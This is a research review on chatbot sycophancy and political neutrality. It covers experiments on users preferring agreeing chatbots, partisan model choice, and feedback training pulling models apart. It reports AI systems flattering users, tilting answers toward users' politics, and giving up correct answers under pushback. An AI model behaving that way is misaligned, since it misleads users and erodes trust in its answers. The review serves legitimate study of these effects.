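The main evidence comes from Rathje and colleagues, whose three experiments covered four political topics and four language models. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate and affirm their views, and another with a version instructed to question their views and open them up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after.

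The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers included roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the results are unlikely to reflect only one party's dislike of being challenged.

People consistently preferred and chose the agreeing chatbots over the disagreeing ones. Tech Policy Press reports that the agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity (roughly, how far a view lies from the middle of the scale) by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and it lowered certainty too. These shifts are small, since 2.68 percentage points would be about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed a single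 brief conversation. Agreeing chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although neither kind was neutral. A chatbot told to affirm whatever it hears will argue for stricter gun laws with supporters and against them with opponents. If anything, the agreeing chatbots should have been rated as more biased, because the disagreeing ones were at least supposed to introduce other perspectives. But participants couldn't see how the agreeing chatbots answered people with other opinions. If participants thought their own views were neutral, as naive realism predicts, those chatbots' answers would have sounded like a fair account of the facts.

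Bias ratings and approval were closely linked in the data that Stray and colleagues collected, so participants may have used the bias ratings partly to express approval. An independent measure of slant wouldn't resolve this doubt, because it wouldn't show what participants meant by their ratings.

### Validation pleases, facts persuade

An agreeing chatbot can tell the user she has a good point and give her facts that support her side. Rathje and colleagues separated these in their third experiment. Some agreeing chatbots gave participants supporting facts, while others only validated their views. Some disagreeing chatbots countered with facts, while others disagreed without giving any.

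The effect on attitudes came mainly from the facts the chatbots gave, while enjoyment depended on validation. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot that gave facts ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one that did the same. When the chatbots gave no facts, the researchers found no such difference.

A thumbs-up from a user who enjoyed the conversation may therefore be poor evidence of whether the facts were one-sided. A chatbot might also be able to validate users without slanting the facts. It could tell the woman who favours stricter gun laws that her worry about gun deaths is reasonable, then give her the strongest evidence on both sides. The experiment did not test this combination, so it doesn't show whether she would enjoy such an answer or see it as unbiased.

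The separate effects of validation and facts could also explain why GPT-4o without special instructions did not detectably make attitudes more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Tech Policy Press interprets this to mean that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic one. But a model could be quite validating and still give a mixture of facts, so users might enjoy it without becoming more extreme.

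### People can notice agreement without seeing bias

People do recognise excessive agreement when researchers ask them about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots that researchers had made more or less sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic ones far higher on "uncritical agreement" (*d* = 2.17). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a more sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 94% of the time. Participants saw a much smaller difference in how excited the chatbots sounded (*d* = 0.46). These conversations were about personal and moral matters, so results might differ for political ones.

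People notice sycophancy much less when nobody draws their attention to it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes interviews with 24 people who had used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, on a technical task. The interviewer asked whether they had noticed any differences, without suggesting there were any. The great majority could not tell the two styles apart. Five people noticed slight differences but put them down to factors like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. The difficulty of the task also distracted many participants.

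One participant in that study rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had diagnosed overfitting (when a model fits its training examples too closely), which the participant still thought might not be the problem. People who judge a chatbot's reliability by whether it agrees with them may not think they want agreement.

Someone can recognise that a chatbot agreed with everything she said and still call it unbiased, since she thinks it agreed because she was right. Researchers would miss this if they asked only about agreement or only about bias.

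### An accuracy-first chatbot that people liked less

Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that supported a user's view with chatbots that challenged it. Naveed and Fain included a chatbot that puts accuracy ahead of agreement, which is closer to what many people say they want. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions.

The accuracy-first version, called "objective" in the study, had instructions to judge claims on their merits, point out faults in the user's reasoning and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid argument. It also had to be respectful and not disagree for the sake of it. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons the user might be right before gently raising concerns. The strongly sycophantic version put agreement and validation ahead of accuracy. The default version had no extra instructions.

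The researchers first ran all four versions on standard tests. MMLU-Pro measures general knowledge and, as used here, gave no hint of what a user believed. In TruthfulQA, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answer and argued for an incorrect or alternative one. In another test, the chatbot received two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side, and the researchers recorded how often it told both people that they were not in the wrong. The last two columns below show how many points higher, on a five-point scale, the 200 people in the experiment rated each version than the accuracy-first one.

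| Version | Accuracy without pushback | Accuracy after pushback | Backed both sides of a quarrel | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53% | 81.9% | 19% | baseline | baseline |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The instructions hardly changed how well the chatbot answered neutral questions, but they greatly changed how well it stuck to correct answers under pressure.

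Each participant talked with one version of the AI about three proposals: stronger content moderation by social media companies, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Discussions could last up to seven exchanges but averaged fewer than four. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other. They also trusted it less than the default version (3.73 compared with 4.26).

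Making the chatbot more agreeable than the default did not detectably increase users' respect, satisfaction or trust. The default may already have been agreeable enough. It validated users in 78% of replies on a set of social questions, compared with 50% for the accuracy-first version. The default's average satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement.

Most people may dislike a chatbot that challenges them more than they enjoy one that goes out of its way to agree. If so, developers would gain less approval from adding flattery than they might expect, but could still lose approval by making a chatbot more willing to correct people.

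People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, and Naveed and Fain detected no difference in this rate between versions. With 200 people, their experiment could easily have missed attitude shifts as small as those Rathje and colleagues found, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Confidence rose on average, but it fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. The size of this difference is uncertain, and the overall comparison of the four versions fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. A drop in confidence is not necessarily a bad result for someone who asked for an unbiased answer. The ratings can't show whether she learned that the case for banning plastics is weaker than she thought or the chatbot wore her down.

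In the second experiment, 198 other people used the same four versions to get feedback on their writing. They each drafted an email complaining about the wrong headphones and another about noisy neighbours, then revised them. A separate AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ detectably between versions. People using the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 to 9 for the others.

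Someone who preferred a more agreeable version for these emails would therefore not have missed out on noticeably better help. The tasks may have been too easy for better criticism to make much difference. An adviser that gave up correct answers so readily could do more damage on a harder task, such as checking a faulty argument.

### The manner of disagreement

Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how much it agreed. On the social questions, the accuracy-first version avoided direct disagreement in 54% of replies, compared with 81% for the default. Participants may have objected to its bluntness, the disagreement itself, or both.

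The difference in respect was larger than the differences in satisfaction and trust. This might mean that manner was the main problem, but people can also take disagreement as disrespect, even from a chatbot instructed to be respectful. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people complained that the opposing chatbot was rigid and inconsistent, but described both the balanced and reinforcing chatbots as friendly, responsive and knowledgeable. The balanced chatbot seems to have received this praise without taking the user's side.

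People may not recognise disagreement when it is very polite, which makes its effects hard to test. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and civilly agreed or disagreed with them. Some participants misjudged which side it was on. At first, people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from the opposing party appeared to become less hostile to that party than people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own. The effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

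The same experiment shows that agreement is not guaranteed to please people, because it can also matter who agrees with them. People found conversations less satisfying when the chatbot defied their expectations, either by disagreeing as a member of their own party or by agreeing as a member of the opposing one. Neither kind of conversation detectably changed people's positions.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied GPT-4o's tone and agreement separately. They chose driverless cars as the topic because opinion was fairly evenly divided in an early test. GPT-4o opened each conversation by describing the benefits and risks, then asked what the participant thought. For half of the 224 participants it shifted to their side, and for the other half it kept giving both sides. Its tone was either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and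 professional.

After the conversation, participants said whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or as if it was pretending in order to please them. The researchers reversed these answers to produce a score for authenticity, from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Agreed with the user | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

With a complimentary chatbot, agreement made it seem less authentic. With a neutral one, agreement made it seem more authentic.

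Sun and Wang explain this reversal by how people judge motives. A chatbot that agrees in a matter-of-fact tone may seem to have considered the user's argument and found it convincing. If it also praises her repeatedly, she starts to suspect that it would have agreed with anything. One man used the neutral-toned version, which was instructed to align with whatever he thought. He noticed that it agreed with him, but he said "I think I was making good points" and did not think it was programmed to agree.

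A chatbot that compliments users while still giving both sides also has the advantage of responding to what they said, and its praise seems less calculated because it mentions inconvenient points too. Several participants liked that it acknowledged their opinion and then gave them ideas they had not considered. A neutral chatbot that keeps listing pros and cons may seem mechanical by comparison, as if nothing the user said had affected its answers.

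The evidence on trust is less direct. Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised it in the neutral one, because people who saw a chatbot as more authentic also trusted it more. But agreement also made people less annoyed and less inclined to look for flaws, which was associated with higher trust in the chatbot's competence. For the complimentary chatbot, these effects oppose each other, so its lower perceived authenticity does not show that agreement reduced trust overall.

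The reversal also needs to be replicated. It was only modestly significant, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The reversal fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement raised trust in a chatbot's integrity less when its reply was warm, but that study compared agreement with disagreement, while Sun and Wang compared it with a balanced discussion.

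If Sun and Wang are right, a chatbot could become less flattering and more persuasive at the same time. Sun says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that people often recognise excessive flattery, but that subtle shifts of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect. In the experiment, 73% of people who already leaned one way kept or strengthened their view after talking to a neutral-toned chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 57% after talking to a neutral-toned, balanced one. This is weak evidence of influence, because the percentages include people whose opinions did not change and the experiment found no overall change in attitudes.

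### Mistaken neutrality is the best-supported explanation

Of the three possible explanations for the woman's ratings, the political experiments best support mistaken neutrality, in which she wants a neutral answer and mistakes the agreeing one for neutral. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues described chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Sun and Wang's participants thought a chatbot that agreed with them in a neutral tone was less likely to be pretending in order to please them than one that gave both sides. The second result is particularly useful because it compares an agreeing chatbot with a balanced one.

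There is less evidence that people knowingly choose a slanted chatbot. Of the people who used Sun and Wang's complimentary, agreeing chatbot, 26 wrote sceptical comments about it, which would be nearly half the group if all four groups were the same size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. If these users had mainly wanted an ally, noticing that the chatbot was on their side should not have bothered them so much. Some of the others may have noticed the agreement and liked it, but the comments can't show how many.

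These studies did not record what participants wanted beforehand. A participant who called an agreeing chatbot unbiased was mistaken about it, but she may never have cared much about neutrality, in which case the mistake does not explain her choice. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they want a neutral chatbot, letting them choose a chatbot and then revealing its instructions. If mistaken neutrality explains the choice, people who asked for neutrality should abandon the agreeing chatbot once they know how it works. If they keep it, they are knowingly going against the preference they stated.

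These experiments provide little evidence about whether people later regret liking a chatbot, because participants answered questions about it right after the conversation. Agreement may even make regret less likely. The agreeing chatbots left people more certain of their views, and people who are more certain have less reason to question later whether the answer was fair.

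## Choosing models and wording questions along political lines

In most of the political experiments, researchers decided which chatbot each person talked to. In ordinary life, people choose a chatbot and word their questions themselves, and either choice can lead to answers that share their views, even if they wanted neutral ones. Their choices may also change the chatbots, because companies train them on feedback from users.

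### Picking a model when accuracy pays

Michael Heseltine led an experiment with 1,884 Americans that tested whether people choose AI systems along party lines. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. Participants first judged answers from four AI systems, including Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Later they picked one of the four in a task that paid them for accurate answers.

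The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the systems' real names or neutral labels, and to begin with either political or general knowledge questions. This 2×2 design produced four groups.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. With only two models on offer, a 19.9-point gap could mean that about 60% of one party and 40% of the other picked the same model. Party affected the choice, but many people did not follow their party's tendency.

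The payment makes it less likely that participants knowingly chose agreement over accuracy, since doing so would have cost them money. They may have thought the model closer to their politics was also more accurate, as reasonable inference and mistaken neutrality would both predict. Or they may have thought all four models were about equally accurate, and so expected to lose no money by following their politics. The gap was wider in the paid task, but the payment may not be the reason, because by then participants had also seen and judged the models' answers.

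### Brand or content

In the paid task, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked randomly among four. The rate, calculated from figures Törnberg and colleagues report, was about 77% when people saw the models' names and 65% when they did not.

The 65% suggests that people liked something in the answers themselves, whether accuracy, style or political slant. Showing the models' names added about 12 points. However, these rates cover all participants' loyalty to any model, and Törnberg and colleagues do not report the partisan gaps separately for named and unnamed models, so the published figures can't show whether Republicans picked Grok for what it wrote or for its reputation.

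*@Grok Is This True?* provides more direct evidence that the name matters, from a survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans read AI-written fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Reactions to fact-checks from Perplexity, an AI search company without Grok's political reputation, did not split by party.

Grok's reputation has not always matched its answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes research in which Americans compared anonymous answers on 30 political topics and judged their slant. One of the researchers reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that participants judged Grok's answers the most left-wing among major models released by late summer 2025. A Republican who chose Grok for conservative answers at that time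 might not have got them.

Tests of 2026 models had different results. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, while GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Stray and colleagues found that liberals approved of default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok.

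The models differ more when they have to take sides. In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name a candidate in each of 479 American elections, three times per election. Yam News reports that when the models picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time. But Convovo used the developer interface, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. Most users would never see this contrast, so it can't explain much of their choice of model.

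### Choosing a fact-checker by its sources

People can also choose a chatbot that matches their politics before they have seen any of its answers. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* by building two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both had to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible.

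In one of two studies, 293 people chose which chatbot would check eight political headlines for them. The menu listed some of the outlets each chatbot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but did not label either chatbot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

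Among moderates, 75.4% also chose the left-leaning chatbot, so its outlets seem to have had an advantage in this sample that had little to do with agreement. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 points more likely to choose their own side's chatbot and conservatives about 40 points more likely, so the results don't show that liberals are keener on agreement. Neither comparison shows how many people wanted a slanted fact-checker, because they were not offered a balanced option. As in the older studies of selective exposure to news, people chose based on a description of the source.

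In the other study, 412 people used both chatbots, one after the other. Participants in both studies rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after talking to a chatbot. The average changes were:

| Headline and verdict | Used both chatbots | Chose one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
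| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Chatbots from the other side of politics changed people's minds almost as much as chatbots from their own side. The main exception was that trust in true headlines favouring the other party rose less when participants also saw the chatbot as politically distant. The chatbot's perceived politics made no detectable difference for false headlines.

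So people may prefer a like-minded fact-checker and still learn from one they would not have picked. This matches the earlier experiments on capital punishment, in which people disliked opposing evidence but moved towards it. If the chatbots are about equally accurate, the choice between them therefore affects people's beliefs less than you would expect from the lopsided percentages. These chatbots were nearly equal in accuracy. The left-leaning one labelled 88–91% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80–86%, and the gap was smaller for false headlines.

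The table's second and fourth rows are less reassuring because people also followed the chatbots' mistakes. He and colleagues asked for the second rating right after the conversation, so some participants may have felt they ought to follow the verdict. The changes also may not last.

### Asking for agreement without meaning to

An even-handed system can still give one-sided answers, depending on how the user words her question. Oleg Urminsky of the University of Chicago and his co-author Eugina Leung call this the narrow search effect. Urminsky describes their experiments in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026).

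A person who thinks caffeine is healthy is more likely to search for its benefits, and a person who thinks it is harmful is more likely to search for its risks. Many people word their searches neutrally, but the rest tend to word them in line with what they already believe. A Google search for benefits returned mostly pages about benefits, and a search for risks returned mostly pages about risks, sometimes from the same website. People who saw such results updated their beliefs less than they would have after a broader search.

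The researchers also asked people why they were searching. Those searching for the health effects of caffeine said they wanted to understand the subject better, not to have their views reinforced. They defeated that goal by asking one-sided questions, which got one-sided answers. They did not choose an agreeing answer over a balanced one. Urminsky warns that people might give quite different goals for heated political topics, which the researchers had deliberately avoided.

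ChatGPT produced a similar effect, even though it usually acknowledged the other side. When asked about caffeine's benefits, it described them over a few paragraphs and then added that too much can be harmful. When asked about the risks, it ended by noting that modest amounts are fine for most people. The closing caveat did little to change what readers believed. Readers seem to have responded to how much of the answer supported each side, so an evaluation that only checks whether an answer mentions the opposing view could miss most of the problem.

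Changing the search or the answer was the most effective remedy. An early AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes rewrote slanted queries before searching, such as turning "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" into a question about risks and benefits. The narrow search effect disappeared on the topics where it did this. The researchers then built their own search engine, which secretly broadened some people's queries. They also built two versions of ChatGPT, one told to answer only the question asked and the other to include other relevant information and points of view. People updated their beliefs more with the broader version. Telling people about the problem did not seem to work well, though Urminsky says the researchers could test this only in limited ways.

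Broader answers help only if the added material is as good as the rest. If someone asks where Barack Obama was born, a "broader" answer could add conspiracy theories to the correct one. Urminsky therefore suggests letting people switch easily between narrow and broad results, perhaps with a button marked "Broaden my results". The button would remind even people who rarely clicked it that their results are one selection among several.

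People can signal their views in even more ways when they ask about politics. A supporter of stricter gun laws might ask about "gun safety", and an opponent about "gun grabs". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that loaded terms and built-in premises moved their answers toward the question's slant. Stating one's ideology affected every model's answers more than any other biographical detail did. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the kind of person who seems to be asking.

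A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may not need such a signal. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same questions just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without being told whether memory was on.

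With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, half of what researchers usually call a small effect. The difference lay in what the answers emphasised, and the judges found only 2 outright recommendations on how to vote in 576 answers. These results are preliminary. Almost no single user would notice a shift of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, so the woman in the gun-law example could not correct for it. Even if she carefully asked for both sides in neutral words, she might still get a version that leaned slightly her way.

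### Training on one side's feedback

When people choose chatbots along political lines, each company receives feedback from a different audience. Törnberg and colleagues tested whether this could make models diverge. They trained two copies of the same model, each on preference data from a different simulated audience. One audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other was the reverse.

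The feedback came from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. A simulated Democrat preferred an answer whose option had the most support among real Democrats and rejected one whose option had the least. Simulated Republicans did the same with Republican support. Each copy learned from 50 simulated users per question.

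The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs per model, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular among Democrats, relative to Republicans, than the other copy's answers.

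Some of this divergence is noise, because training is partly random, and the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison. The consistent political direction of the differences is better evidence that the audience mattered. The strength of training also mattered a great deal. With gentler training, the copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, which fits the earlier arithmetic on how training amplifies a small preference.

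The effect sometimes spread to subjects that the feedback had not covered. When the researchers left a whole area, such as foreign policy, out of the training questions, the two versions of Qwen still disagreed on 34–40% of questions about it, depending on the prompt format. The results for Mistral and GPT-OSS were weaker and less consistent.

Pooling the feedback largely prevented the split. In a small test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers replaced more and more of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

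| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each condition had only one run. A separate run with the same settings and no pooling gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so differences of about five points could be due to chance. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much larger than that.

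A company that trains one model on all its users' feedback already pools feedback across political lines to some extent. But if Republicans mostly use one company's chatbot and Democrats another's, pooling would require the companies to share feedback or agree on a common reference set, and they have commercial reasons not to.

Pooling also doesn't stop a model from agreeing with each user separately, so a model that is politically average overall could still give Democrats and Republicans different answers. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on a balanced mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, but this time each example stated the user's party. Mistral then answered Democrats and Republicans differently on about 19–24% of new questions, and Qwen on only 3–4%. The researchers trained each model once, so the contrast between the two is uncertain. Still, the Mistral result illustrates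 the problem that Shapira and colleagues identified with mixing raters who hold opposite opinions.

### When sorting feeds on itself

Users' choice of models and the training of those models on user feedback could reinforce each other. A model that starts slightly to the right attracts more conservatives, learns from their feedback, moves further right and attracts still more of them. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral" and simulated it with 5,000 artificial users and four artificial models.

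Whether a spiral starts depends on how strongly people respond to political differences between models. The simulation represents this with a number, α. To estimate it from the experiment, imagine two models on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), one a distance *d* to the left of centre and the other *d* to the right. A conservative is then 2*d* closer to the second model than to the first, and chooses it with probability

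P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2αd)).

By symmetry, a liberal chooses that same model with probability 1 − P. The partisan gap is the difference between the two:

gap = P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1 = tanh(αd).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 and is close to αd when αd is small. For a gap of 19.9 points and *d* = 0.10, αd must be about 0.202, so α is about 2. But nobody measured how far apart the models seemed to participants. If they seemed only half as far apart, people must have been twice as sensitive to produce the same gap:

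| Partisan gap in the experiment | α if *d* = 0.10 | α if *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points (first task) | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points (paid task) | 2.02 | 4.03 |

A rough calculation from the simulation's equations shows why this matters. The artificial users sit about 0.41 from the centre on average, half of them on each side. If a model starts a small distance *z* to the right, the average position of the users it attracts is about 0.41 × α × *z*. In each round the model moves 5% of the way towards its audience, while a second force, which stands for the developer's efforts to keep the model neutral, pulls it back by 1% of its distance from the centre. The model drifts outwards only if

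0.05 × (0.41αz − z) > 0.01z,

which requires α to be above roughly 2.9. At α = 2, its audience is on average *closer* to the centre than the model is, so their feedback pulls it back. At α = 4, the audience is further out and draws the model after it.

Only one of the four values in the table is high enough for a spiral, and the main simulations use a value close to it, α = 4. The researchers acknowledge that this is near the upper end of the range and that their evidence supports scenarios both with and without a spiral. A spiral would start more easily if people tended to return to the same model, a tendency the main simulations leave out, and less easily with pooled feedback or a stronger pull towards the centre.

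The simulated people respond only to politics. Real users also care about price, quality and which chatbot came with their phone, which would weaken the sorting. The feedback in the training experiments was also artificial, and stronger than real feedback would be, because every simulated Democrat ranked answers by the party's overall opinion. Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, not as an estimate of any chatbot's audience.

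One step in the spiral has not been tested directly. The choice experiment used existing AI systems, which also differ in style, quality and reputation, so it did not show that people can detect the differences partisan feedback creates or would choose a model because of them. Törnberg and colleagues propose offering people the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without labels. If Democrats and Republicans picked each copy at the same rate, feedback could still push the models apart, but the resulting differences would not drive further sorting unless the models' reputations also changed.

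## Balanced answers that both sides approve

Whether users would leave a balanced chatbot for one that shares their politics depends partly on how much they dislike balance. The largest study suggests that most of them mind it very little. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers to political questions. People approved of balanced answers almost as much as ones that argued for their own side, and far more than ones that argued for the other side.

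### Maximum equal approval

The study tests a definition of neutrality proposed in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) and based on a Wikipedia policy. Wikipedia's editors try to describe a dispute so that the main participants agree the text presents their views accurately, even if they agree on nothing else. Under Stray's version for AI, called *maximum equal approval*, a chatbot should answer a controversial question in the way that wins as much approval as possible from each side while keeping approval equal between them. He rejects the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments.

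Equality alone is not enough. Suppose supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws score four answers from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Case for stricter laws | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Case against | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Refusal to answer | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two sides give the refusal equal scores, but both prefer the balanced answer, which rules the refusal out. The other three answers lie on the *Pareto frontier*, which means that no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. Of these three, the balanced answer has the smallest gap between the two sides' scores (0.02), so it is the answer of maximum equal approval.

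In symbols, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average scores for an answer y, and let P be the set of answers on the frontier. The definition picks

y* = the answer y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

If answers could vary smoothly, exactly one answer on the frontier would get equal scores from both sides. If there were two, both sides would score one higher than the other, and the lower one would not be on the frontier. Researchers can test only a few answers, so they choose the one whose two scores are closest to equal.

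### What balance costs

Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that depend on values, such as abortion, student debt and gun control. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to highly charged. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were a one-sided case for each position and a balanced answer. To make the balanced answer, it shortened both cases to paragraphs of equal length and added a brief opening and a closing about the trade-offs.

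Each participant stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The resulting dataset, PARETO, shows how people on opposite sides reacted to the same text. In the table of average approval scores, "conservative" and "liberal" refer to a person's position on the issue, which did not always match their general politics.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
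|---|---|---|
| Conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

People on each side rated the balanced answer 0.06 lower than the answer that argued their own case. That is a drop of about 8%, or roughly a quarter of one step on the five-point scale they used. They rated the answer that argued the opposite case a further 0.21 lower. An experiment with only agreeing and opposing answers would have found only the total drop of 0.27, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a dislike of neutrality.

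People were not enthusiastic about the balanced answers. Their average reaction was slightly below 0.75, the score for plain approval. Still, Stray had speculated in 2025 that perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of even the best answer to a question as divisive as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. PARETO did not include Gaza, but on each of its 20 issues, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

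The balanced answer achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. The GPT and Gemini defaults came next, with three issues each. The balanced answer came first just as often when the researchers compared the ratio of the two sides' scores, or looked only at the lower score. Grok's default resembles the refusal in the invented example. The two sides' scores for it were almost equal, but it reached the frontier on only one issue. GPT's default had the largest liberal lean. Replacing it with the balanced answer would lower approval by 0.03 among liberals and raise it by 0.08 among conservatives.

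Participants also said whether they thought each answer was fair. The penalty for balance nearly disappeared on this question, with agreement falling by at most 2% on average. This is encouraging for balanced answers, but it also means that people found a one-sided case for their own view about as fair as a text that gave both sides equal space. GPT had instructions to state the one-sided arguments as facts, without attributing them to anyone. People may therefore have mistaken these answers for neutral ones, or they may have used "fair" to mean that they liked the answer.

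### Where the loss is larger

The averages hide some large losses. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26% among conservatives compared with the answer that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, it lost 14% among liberals. The balanced answers gave both sides equal room, so Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people's disapproval of including the other side at all. The answers also ended by listing trade-offs, and someone who believes abortion kills a child may not accept that there are any.

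One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Like the PRISM participants who used "unbiased" to mean correct, this person would presumably have called the answer unbiased only if it had rejected vouchers.

Strong dislike of balanced answers was rare. People gave them very low scores in 4% of cases, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones, which were often shown to people on the opposing side. An AI model sorted participants' written comments by the reasons given. Participants called the text unclear or incoherent in 20% of comments on strongly disliked balanced answers, twice the rate for disliked default answers, and complained of false balance in 10%. Fitting two arguments into 150 words may have made some answers hard to follow.

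More surprisingly, 45% of these comments included a complaint that the answer was one-sided. Some of these complaints may have been right, because paragraphs of equal length can contain arguments of unequal strength. But the students who watched the Beirut news reports reacted similarly, with each group thinking that the same coverage favoured the other side. Complaints of one-sidedness appeared in fewer than 2% of all ratings of balanced answers.

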